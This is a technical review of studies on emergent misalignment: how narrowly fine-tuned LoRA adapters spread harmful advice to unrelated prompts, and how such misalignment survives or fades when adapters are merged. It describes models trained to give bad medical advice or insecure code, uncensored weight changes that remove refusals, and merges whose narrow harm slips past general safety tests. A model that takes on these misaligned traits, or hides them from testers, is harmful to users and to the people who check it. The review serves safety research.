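Suppose that s makes up 80% of the squared length of x, and that the parts specific to each subject are perpendicular to s and to each other. The adapter then pushes a prompt about marriage, s + o, 80% as hard as a medical prompt. An adapter that responded only to m would avoid this, but its a would have to be about 2.2 times as long to push medical prompts equally hard. When every training prompt is medical, nothing in training favors that longer a. A real model has many layers and could separate the subjects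 in other ways, so this example shows only why the broad adapter, which needs a shorter a, is the default.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in a 2026 follow-up and found that models reach the general one much more easily, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, then tried to reach a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down, since an abrupt change might move training to a different solution. A narrow solution would show up as a run that fit the training data better than another run and still gave better answers to general questions. The largest gap of this kind shrank steadily as they tested more questions, as noise would. In most of their runs, across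 several models and datasets, a closer fit to the training data went with more misalignment elsewhere. They did not find a narrow solution through ordinary changes to the schedule, but they searched with only one model and one dataset, so such solutions may exist.

Limited adapter capacity may add to the effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Meanwhile, the share of insecure code in the model's answers rose, though unevenly. The study's explanation is that a small adapter has no room to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a misaligned tendency that the model already has and that happens to help.

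The support for this explanation is mixed. Before training, shifting the model's activations toward the misaligned direction made the insecure code easier to predict, while a random shift did not. But the same shift also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, so most of the effect was not specific to insecure code. Misalignment also did not depend on rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where it stayed low at every rank. And with bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model learned the broad solution even under full fine-tuning, where every weight is free to change, and was misaligned 22% of the time.

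### The adapter as a steering vector

A narrowly trained adapter may change answers to unrelated prompts because it does little more than add the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. This would make it similar to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a rank-1 adapter is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If that strength, a·x, is about the same for all prompts, the adapter is in effect a constant steering vector.

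An adapter of higher rank has no such restriction, so it is more informative to find one behaving this way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. These could push the layer's output in 64 independent directions. The tasks all test out-of-context generalization:

- In the risk task, the model learns always to choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, with no label saying which is which. The test asks the model about its own attitude to risk.
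- In the location task, the model learns distances and compass directions between known cities and one with a codename such as "City 12345". The test asks which city it is, along with other facts about it.
- In the function task, the model learns the outputs of a Python function whose name is six random letters. The test asks for a description of the function.

For each task, Wang and colleagues ran the adapted model on one training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text, which gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs. Nearly every pair, including those that matched a training token with a Trafalgar token, had a cosine with an absolute value close to 1, so the vectors lay along essentially one direction, although the adapter had 64 available.

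The test shows that the adapter always pushes along the same line, which is slightly weaker than showing that the push is the same vector on every prompt. The absolute value of a cosine ignores both length and sign, so the push could vary in strength or even reverse direction between prompts.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the direction alone could replace the adapter. They averaged the 20 vectors from the training example, scaled the result to the adapter's typical strength, and added it to the original model. On the function task, this worked about as well as the adapter in the early layers, although the results varied more and generalized less well. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks.

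They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant idea, such as caution or the city of London, and that many parts of the model use this representation. Strengthening it would be an easy way to fit the training data, but would also change everything else that depends on it. The vector for safe choices fits this hypothesis well, since the words closest to it in the model's vocabulary include "cautious" and "lowering", as well as Chinese, Japanese and Russian words for reduction. The adapters' vectors for the other tasks could not be read this way.

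The account has several gaps. Each adapter changed only one layer, chosen because it worked best, whereas most merged adapters change every layer. On the location and function tasks, adapters on all layers learned the training data but almost completely failed the test, so there was little generalization for a steering vector to explain. The vectors trained from scratch were also not constant across tokens, because the researchers added them only at the codename for locations and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for risk. A fourth task used a backdoor, and its odd result is better discussed with the other evidence on triggers.

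When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same function with a new random seed, the new vector had low cosine similarity to the first. Different vectors can produce the same behavior, so two adapters that change the model in seemingly unrelated directions may still have learned the same trait.

None of these tasks involves misalignment, which Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the model with and without it on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations. When they added three times that average to the original model's activations, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Overall, these answers were more common than in the fine-tuned model and contained less stray code.

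This shows that a constant push taken from a narrow task can do broad damage, but it is limited evidence about adapters because the push was three times its natural size and the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. Such benchmarks mainly measure whether the model stops refusing, while emergent misalignment concerns harmful answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues tried one of the same benchmarks on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors also weakened refusals.

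For ordinary traits, the best evidence is still from *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, where adapters kept 88% of their effect when only the shift common to all prompts remained. A constant shift may well explain most of a leak, but it doesn't explain why some prompts are affected much more than others.

### Which prompts the trait reaches

Li and colleagues found that they could use the original model's activations to predict where a trait would spread, before any harmful training. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73,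 where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Without fine-tuning, the average was −0.07. The −0.73 figure comes from the best layer for each model and from prompts grouped in bins of up to 20, so the harmfulness of a single answer is probably harder to predict.

If an adapter applied exactly the same push on every prompt, a prompt's distance from the training data should matter less than it does, unless distant prompts leave less room for harmful answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by having a judge rate how much freedom each prompt leaves the answer. For insecure code, that freedom had no strong link to distance, so it cannot explain the pattern alone. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so their open-endedness may explain part of the correlation.

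In a separate comparison, they told the four original models to be evil with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged only −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment differs from switching on a general evil persona. But this conclusion holds for only some of the models. The correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the system prompt produced almost the same pattern as the fine-tuning.

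Behavior leaks more into prompts whose format is close to that of the training data. Most test questions ask for advice, as do the prompts in the medical, financial and sports datasets. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code, misalignment on the usual eight questions fell by 52.5% on average. Bad medical advice may be known as a potent dataset partly because it resembles the test questions.

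In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from the task it sets. They wrote harmful training data for three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), then trained an adapter on each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, except that it spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. These results suggest that an adapter trained on bad medical advice is more likely to produce harmful financial advice than harmful medical summaries, a difference that a safety test varying only the subject would not detect.

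Researchers can't fully control what a model already knows when it has been trained on natural language, so Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labeled "misaligned". If the model already knew a task well when the bad fine-tuning began, the misaligned answer spread further across subjects, although this comparison covers only six tasks. A possible reason is that the model uses the same machinery for a well-learned task in every subject, so changing it for one subject changes it for all.

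For the hardest task, the misaligned answer's spread to other subjects increased from about 7% to 15% as its share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. These artificial answers have no harmful meaning, so the experiment can show how a learned response spreads but not whether a model's knowledge of human malice makes the response spread faster.

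Zhang and colleagues compared real language models before and after fine-tuning. Across 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful topics, the fine-tuned model's alignment scores correlated with the pretrained model's at about 0.3 on average. The activations that a prompt produced before the bad fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its alignment score afterward. The starting model therefore helps determine where misalignment appears, but it cannot be the only factor, because the same starting model gives different patterns after training on different datasets.

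### From the in-domain rate to the out-of-domain rate

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that a trait's strength on the subject it was trained on often predicts its strength on other subjects. They fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5 at 14 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the rest. They trained an unsafe persona to give dangerous advice, using either medical or extreme-sports questions, and a sycophantic persona to agree with whatever the user believed, using either legal or medical questions. They tested each persona on its training subject and four or five others, such as cooking and home repairs for the unsafe persona.

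The researchers varied the learning rate by a factor of a million. On the larger Qwen model they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Some runs used adapters of rank 1 to 256 and others changed all the weights. The runs therefore ranged from models that had learned almost nothing to models that gave unsafe answers nearly every time. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

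Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on that curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where raw rates are bunched together. The slope β is how much the out-of-domain position rises when the in-domain position rises by 1. The intercept α is the out-of-domain position when the in-domain rate is 50%.

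Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models and obtained an R² of at least 0.9 on 14 pairs of subjects, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. The wide range of learning rates contributes to these high values, since a line fits more easily when the points are spread far apart.

A simple model, not one that they propose, shows how a constant push could produce such a line. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer once the push exceeds that prompt's threshold, and the thresholds on each subject follow a bell curve. Let the push be t on medical prompts and ct on home-repair prompts. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread of the medical thresholds, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the home-repair thresholds, then

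Φ⁻¹(medical rate) = (t − μ₁)/σ₁ and Φ⁻¹(home-repair rate) = (ct − μ₂)/σ₂

Eliminating t gives a straight line with slope β = cσ₁/σ₂. Training harder changes t, which moves the model along this line. The line changes only if there is a change in how much of the push reaches the second subject or in how the thresholds are spread.

Predicting results for a new model is a harder test than fitting a line to old ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and applied it to the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, the line did worse than guessing the new model's average. The median error was about ten percentage points for both personas. This is accurate enough to distinguish a mild leak from a severe one, but not to certify an adapter as safe. The method also requires existing measurements of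 the same pair of subjects on other models.

OLMo-3-7B was the main exception. After the models learned unsafe extreme sports advice, the slope relating the decline in their medical answers to the decline in their sports answers was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. A line fitted to those four would overstate how quickly OLMo's medical answers deteriorate.

The rates also depend on a broad definition of "unsafe". Of 547,156 answers to medical and home-repair questions, the study's own judge labeled 25.4% unsafe. Another judge, using the stricter questions from Betley's group, labeled only 4.3% misaligned. Both methods produced similar lines. The behavior that spreads is usually careless advice, such as telling someone to skip protective gear, and much less often anything a reader would call evil.

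### Changing the slope by choosing layers

If training harder only moves a model along the line, a developer who wants a strong medical persona without unsafe cooking advice needs a different line. The usual ways of restraining training did not produce one. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that slopes differed by at most 0.13, both between adapters and full fine-tuning and across the weight-decay settings. Lower ranks and stronger penalties can still reduce a leak, but mainly by also weakening the trait on its own subject.

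This appears to conflict with the insecure-code result, where raising the rank in a 32-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated broad misalignment while the narrow habit grew. The two experiments used different data and model sizes, and the rank effect was absent at 14 billion parameters, the largest size that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. Rank may matter when a large model learns something far removed from ordinary advice, but changing it seems to be the wrong way to control broad misalignment in smaller models trained on bad advice.

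Choosing which layers to train worked better. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three on all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. For transfer from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three.

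Suppose an adapter gives unsafe medical answers 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, and the intercept is −0.5 in both cases. The intercept value is made up for this example and isn't from the study.

- With the first three layers trained, −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, and Φ(0.31) is about 62%.
- With the last three layers trained, −0.5 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.03, and Φ(−0.03) is about 49%.

Training the late layers thus keeps the behavior out of about 13 in every 100 home-repair answers. With equal intercepts, the benefit disappears at an in-domain rate of 50%, where both lines give 31%. At an in-domain rate of 10%, training the late layers causes more leakage, 16% compared with 10%. A lower slope alone therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller leak.

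Real intercepts differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the observed rates directly. They paired runs that trained early layers with runs that trained late layers, matching in-domain rates to within two points of each other. The late-layer run leaked less in 63% of all 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, it leaked less in 94%, with a median difference of 28 points. Training late layers instead of early ones therefore reduced leakage substantially only for strongly learned traits. About three quarters of the paired runs came from the larger Qwen model.

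Whether the researchers trained early or late layers, the model was sycophantic about as often outside the training domain as within it. For example, a model that had learned to flatter people about the law flattered them just as much about money. This may be because agreeing with the user is so nearly the same act on every subject that there is no narrower version to learn.

It is unknown why depth matters for unsafe advice. In the larger Qwen model, steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, and the slopes under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the layers that spread a trait most are also the ones where a steering vector works best. Adding a constant vector in one layer can reproduce the trait, but not the effect of which layers were trained.

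Late-layer training may also limit generalization that a developer wants. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes. A developer who uses late-layer training to keep bad medical advice out of cooking answers should expect useful skills to generalize less too.

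## Which behaviors survive when adapters are merged

Zhou and Rodolà found that merging a misaligned medical adapter with a harmless one reduced its misalignment by more than it reduced the adapter's strength. At a mixing weight of 0.4, the medical adapter entered the merged model at 60% of its trained strength, but only 37% of its misalignment remained on medical questions and 10% on general ones. When the partner was also misaligned, nearly all of the general misalignment survived.

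### Measuring what survives

Zhou and Rodolà used four adapters that Edward Turner's group had released for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each was trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They mixed each one linearly with a second adapter, whose share ranged from 10% to 60%. The second adapter was another misaligned one, a benign one trained on an unrelated task, or a random one. They rescaled the second adapter matrix by matrix to match the first in size.

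The released adapters came with eight general questions, which measure broad misalignment, and a medical version of each. Zhou and Rodolà wrote eight financial versions in the same way before generating any answers, so they could not have tuned the questions to the result. New questions were necessary because medicine is outside the financial adapters' training domain, so the medical questions would also have measured broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà treat the medical adapters as the main evidence because they did not write the medical questions themselves.

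Most of the rates with benign partners are based on about 1,400 coherent answers each. The merges of two misaligned adapters and the comparison of merge rules are based on 480, which is enough to detect large effects but not small ones. On a sample of 621 answers, a second judge from a different developer agreed with the first well beyond chance (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### When both adapters are misaligned

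The table shows how much broad misalignment remained as the partner's share grew. When both adapters were misaligned, retention is measured against the weighted average of their rates.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
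| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters preserved between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment, whatever their shares of the merge. This is probably because the two adapters push the model in similar ways, which they can do even if their weight changes are nearly perpendicular. Someone who merges a medical and a financial adapter, hoping each will dilute the other's faults, therefore gets a model about as misaligned as the two were on average.

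The result covers only one pair of adapters per base model, and both had learned to give bad advice. Bad medical advice and insecure code seem to have less in common inside the model, so less of each behavior might survive a merge of those two adapters.

### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

Merging with a benign adapter reduced both narrow and broad misalignment, but broad misalignment fell faster. For the Qwen medical adapter, narrow retention exceeded broad retention by 8 points when the benign adapter's share was 10%, and by 27 points when it was 40%. Across the four adapters and seven shares, narrow retention was significantly higher in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly lower in none. Most of the other six were at a 10% share, where little had faded, or at shares where both behaviors had almost disappeared. A repeat of the test on Llama, with a math adapter and a retrieval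 adapter as partners, also found significantly higher narrow retention in 22 of 28 comparisons.

The gap between how much broad and narrow misalignment survives varies between adapters. With a random partner at a 25% share, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow misalignment, while the Qwen financial adapter kept 87% and 88%. The financial adapters generally faded later, and their gaps opened at larger shares.

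This order of fading can mislead anyone who tests a merged model only for broad misalignment. Suppose the medical adapter alone gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones (both rates are made up). Keeping 10% of the first rate and 37% of the second leaves 3% and 22% in the merged model. A tester who reads 20 of its general answers then has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reading 20 medical answers would expose the problem 99% of the time, but the tester has to know to ask about medicine.

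Zhou and Rodolà think the two behaviors fade at different speeds because the adapter stores the narrow one redundantly. To test this, they removed the partner adapter and kept random subsets of each adapter's entries. The narrow behavior survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons.

A simpler explanation also fits. Suppose again that a prompt gets a misaligned answer when the adapter's push exceeds the prompt's threshold, and that thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a spread of 1. Suppose also that the push is 6 on medical prompts and 3.7 on general ones.

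- At full strength, the rates are Φ(6 − 4) = 98% and Φ(3.7 − 4) = 38%.
- At 60% strength, the pushes fall to 3.6 and 2.2, and the rates to Φ(−0.4) = 34% and Φ(−1.8) = 4%.

Retention is then about 35% for medical prompts and 10% for general ones, close to what Zhou and Rodolà measured. Other invented numbers would fit less well, so the example is weak evidence about real adapters. But it does show that a single push that starts out weaker on general prompts can produce both rates of decline, even if the adapter stores the two behaviors the same way. If real adapters work this way, merging with a benign partner would resemble training the adapter less. Zhou and Rodolà also saw the same pattern when they scaled the adapters down without merging them, which again suggests that weakening is enough to produce it.

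They draw a different conclusion from a test of which entries matter. Keeping only the largest quarter of a Qwen adapter's entries preserved 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. They infer that an adapter can lose most of its entries and still keep most of its behavior, and that mixing weakens the behavior by changing the direction of the weight change. But keeping a random half of the entries also halves the adapter's average contribution unless the remaining entries are scaled up. That alone could explain why a random half left 1% of the broad misalignment, the same as an equal mix with a benign adapter.

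All these experiments merge LoRA adapters, so they don't cover merges of fully fine-tuned models, which also change parts that adapters leave alone. Most also rescale the partner adapter, which people merging downloaded adapters rarely do, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test at the adapters' natural sizes. With the math adapter, the gap between narrow and broad misalignment was significant at all five shares they tried. With the retrieval adapter, a 10% share eliminated both kinds of misalignment. They describe the retrieval adapter as a strongly aligning partner, but at matched size it had behaved like the others, so much of its effect probably came from its size.

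### An ability that merging did not rebuild

Some abilities become strong only when a model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied one such ability in activation oracles, adapters that let a model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent adapter had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about system prompts. A joint oracle had learned both tasks in one training run. They tested the oracles on a task none had practiced, extracting a secret word that the model being read had learned to conceal.

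On prompts where the base model didn't already reveal the secret word, the joint oracle found it 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà merged the two parents using a linear mix, TIES, and weights calculated to match the joint oracle closely, and these merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words. On classification, which one parent had been trained for, it reached 84% of the joint oracle's margin over guessing.

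The geometry suggests a reason. A weighted merge of the parents always has the form αΔW₁ + βΔW₂. If the two weight changes are arrows lying on a tabletop, every such merge also lies on the tabletop. The joint oracle's weight change can point partly upward, and then no choice of α and β reaches it. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the nearest point on the tabletop by minimizing

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW₁ − βΔW₂‖²

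The best fit captured only 37% of the squared length of the joint weight change for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma-2-9B-IT. Choosing α and β separately for each weight matrix raised these figures to 40% and 33%. The parents were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so the poor fit was not caused by one parent canceling the other.

The ability depends on both the best fit and the leftover part. When Zhou and Rodolà attached the leftover part alone to the base model, it scored 0% on every secret word. When they added increasing amounts of it to the best fit, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

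The failed merges are better evidence than the geometry. Separate training runs can reach the same behavior through nearly perpendicular weight changes, so even a second joint oracle might lie mostly outside the plane spanned by the two parents. Adding back the whole leftover also recreates the joint oracle by definition. The reported cosine between the leftover and the classification parent is −0.43 for Qwen, but the leftover from a least-squares fit must be perpendicular to both parents, so perhaps that figure describes a different leftover. These objections don't apply to the merges, which include TIES, a method that can leave the plane because it treats each entry differently.

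This result is mildly reassuring about leaks, because a harmful ability that arises only in joint training may also fail to appear in a merge. But the evidence covers only one ability in an unusual kind of adapter, and that ability was weak in both parent adapters rather than absent.

### Merge rules and unwanted behavior

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five merge rules. The table shows how much misalignment remained when a benign partner had a 25% share. Magnitude pruning drops an adapter's smallest entries before mixing, and DARE-TIES applies DARE's random dropping and then the TIES sign vote.

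| Merge rule | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36% | 57% | 25% | 53% |
| DARE | 50% | 66% | 38% | 60% |
| Magnitude pruning | 37% | 57% | 20% | 41% |
| TIES | 19% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| DARE-TIES | 25% | 48% | 15% | 36% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. The linear row appears to repeat the main experiment with fewer answers, but it shows 36% broad misalignment for Qwen, compared with 51% in the main experiment. The difference between DARE and TIES is more reliable, since DARE preserved more of both kinds of misalignment at every share from 10% to 40%, on both models. At an equal mix, almost no misalignment remained under any rule.

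Song and Zheng cite evidence that DARE can reduce the spread of misaligned behavior by dropping the redundant parameters that carry it. In these results, however, the misalignment survives along with the skill, because DARE scales up the parameters it keeps and so preserves the adapter's average effect.

TIES removed more of the misalignment, but it isn't a safety filter, because it also weakened the narrow behavior and would probably weaken a useful skill. It left the Qwen model with 44% of its narrow misalignment but only 19% of its broad misalignment, which makes testing with general questions even more misleading. Trimming is unlikely to be the main cause of the reduction, given how much of the behavior survives in the largest quarter of the entries. The sign vote is a more likely cause, although Zhou and Rodolà did not test it separately.

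### Personality adapters

Personality is a natural test of whether merged traits stay independent, because people want to adjust several traits at once. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward the high and low ends of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained each of the ten versions on 10,000 dialogues. They then added the resulting weight changes to the original model at various strengths and gave the modified models a 44-item personality questionnaire. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

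When Sun and colleagues added one weight change at a time, the correlation between its strength and the score for its trait was above 0.9. The average correlation fell to 0.575 when they added five at once, one for each trait. DARE raised it to 0.646, which is consistent with Zhou and Rodolà's merges, where DARE preserved traits. TIES barely changed it. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.834.

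Interference between traits may not explain the whole drop in correlation. Sun and colleagues varied single weight changes up to twice their trained strength, but kept each one between 0.1 and 0.4 in the five-way merges because larger totals damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. A narrower range tends to lower a correlation even without interference.

There is better evidence that the weight changes share something besides personality. Their pairwise cosines exceeded 0.3, although half of the weight changes came from training toward the opposite end of a trait. Subtracting the high-agreeableness weight change lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 2.60. Subtracting the low-agreeableness one should have raised the score, but lowered it to 3.60. For the other four traits, subtracting either weight change also lowered the score, though by less for the low end. Sun and colleagues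 conclude that subtraction reverses a trait, but they also noticed that the altered models often disclaimed having feelings. They suggest that all ten weight changes contain a general conversational style, so subtracting any of them removes some of that style too.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) also trained adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait, and here the two adapters for each trait did point in opposite directions. A teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected example answers, which seems to have kept shared style out of the difference between them. Adding an adapter that lowered conscientiousness to one that raised extraversion left both traits close to the levels each adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. A control adapter, trained not to change any of the five traits, made the model apologize for mistakes it hadn't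 made almost as often as the adapter that raised agreeableness did. Some of the apparent leakage between personality adapters may therefore come from their common training procedure.

Even a single adapter doesn't always have its largest effect on the trait it was trained to change. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, a set of unsigned working notes, describes retraining the ten adapters with only the first stage of the procedure. All ten moved their intended trait in the right direction, but two moved another trait more.

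In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the personas are styles of helping, either warm or impersonal and either concise or thorough. For a user who wants a warm and concise reply, the system adds the two matching adapters and can subtract a fraction of the two opposite ones. At one setting, the warm and concise adapters are each weighted 0.75, and the impersonal and thorough adapters are each weighted −0.25. The four weights always sum to 1, so any style common to all four adapters enters the merged model once, whereas a plain sum of two adapters would include it twice. On validation data, tuned weights worked better than a plain sum or average.

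A judge model then compared the merged adapter with each of the two main adapters it was made from. A score of 50% would mean that merging did not help.

| Requested style | Win rate against the voice adapter alone | Win rate against the length adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

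Two of the four merged adapters clearly beat both of the adapters they were made from. The merge of the impersonal and concise adapters was hardly better than either one alone, perhaps because a short answer already tends to sound impersonal. Shen and colleagues tested only requests that stated both preferences, so their results show whether the wanted styles combined, but not what else changed.

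In *Persona Cartography*, lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often, while raising it made the model refuse more harmless ones. A merge meant to change an assistant's personality can therefore also change which requests it refuses.

### Refusal and toxicity

Early work focused on contamination by a bad model. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. They proposed tuning the merge with generated safety examples and examples from each specialty. Later studies support the warning but show that a misaligned model isn't the only danger, and that including one doesn't always harm the merged model.

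Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three chat models. To each chat model they added either a math adapter or the weight change from an "uncensored" version, altered to stop it refusing. They then sent a fixed set of 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed. Before merging, the rates of harmful answers were 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Mistral-7B. The uncensored weight change raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. The math adapter lowered these two rates to 9% and 7% at best, but they traced most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

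In Mistral, by contrast, the math adapter and the uncensored weight change had almost indistinguishable effects, both raising the rate to between 51% and 65%. A benign adapter can therefore weaken refusals if the chat model's refusals are weak to begin with.

The choice of merge rule made little difference in Ma and colleagues' tests, where the results for four rules were within 3.5 points of each other. Zhou and Rodolà, however, found large differences between DARE and TIES. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues added one weight change at a time to a chat model, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve.

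A model can also be merged with its own pretrained version, which has not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with their pretrained versions to reduce overconfidence, and checked the effect on toxicity. With 10% of the pretrained weights mixed in, Gemma-3-12B's safety score on a test of toxic language fell from 86.4 to 58.2, while its score for following instructions fell only from 77.1 to 76.2. The pretrained model scored 43.2 and 19.4 on the two tests, so the merged model kept 35% of the safety gain from chat training and 98% of the gain in following instructions.

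In Qwen2.5-7B, the same 10% share of pretrained weights cut the safety score from 82.8 to 58.1, and a larger share hardly changed it. The abrupt drop in both models, followed by little change at the next step, could partly reflect a difference in how the test treated merged and unmerged models. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind is never less safe than the pretrained model, which is public anyway. Their Qwen results don't quite support this, since the pretrained model scored 60.3 and every merge scored slightly lower.

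Fine-tuning a chat model on a new task often weakens its refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and reports that this reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task. For an adapter, this means multiplying its weight change, ΔW, by a number below 1, much like merging it with an adapter that changes nothing. If a side effect fades faster than the trained skill, as broad misalignment did, scaling down ΔW is a sensible way to reduce it.

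Safety behaviors can also displace one another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, training one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares, using four merging rules.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
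|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge (averaging along an arc) | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived almost intact, but grading collapsed. Refusal also spread to harmless requests, which the merged models answered less often than the original model did. The two weight changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in size, because the refusal training used about 29 times as many examples and its weight change was four to five times as large in every layer.

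They tested this by retraining the refusal model on the same number of examples as the grading model. If training set size fully explained the difference, grading should have recovered. It recovered slightly under DARE-TIES, to 20.0%, while refusal fell to 29.2%, but grading stayed at 10.5% or below under the other three rules. Another possible reason is that the original model already refused 28.7% of the harmful requests but almost never produced a correct grade, so a half-strength weight change may be enough to strengthen refusal but too little to establish grading. Applying the grading model's weight change alone at half strength would test this.

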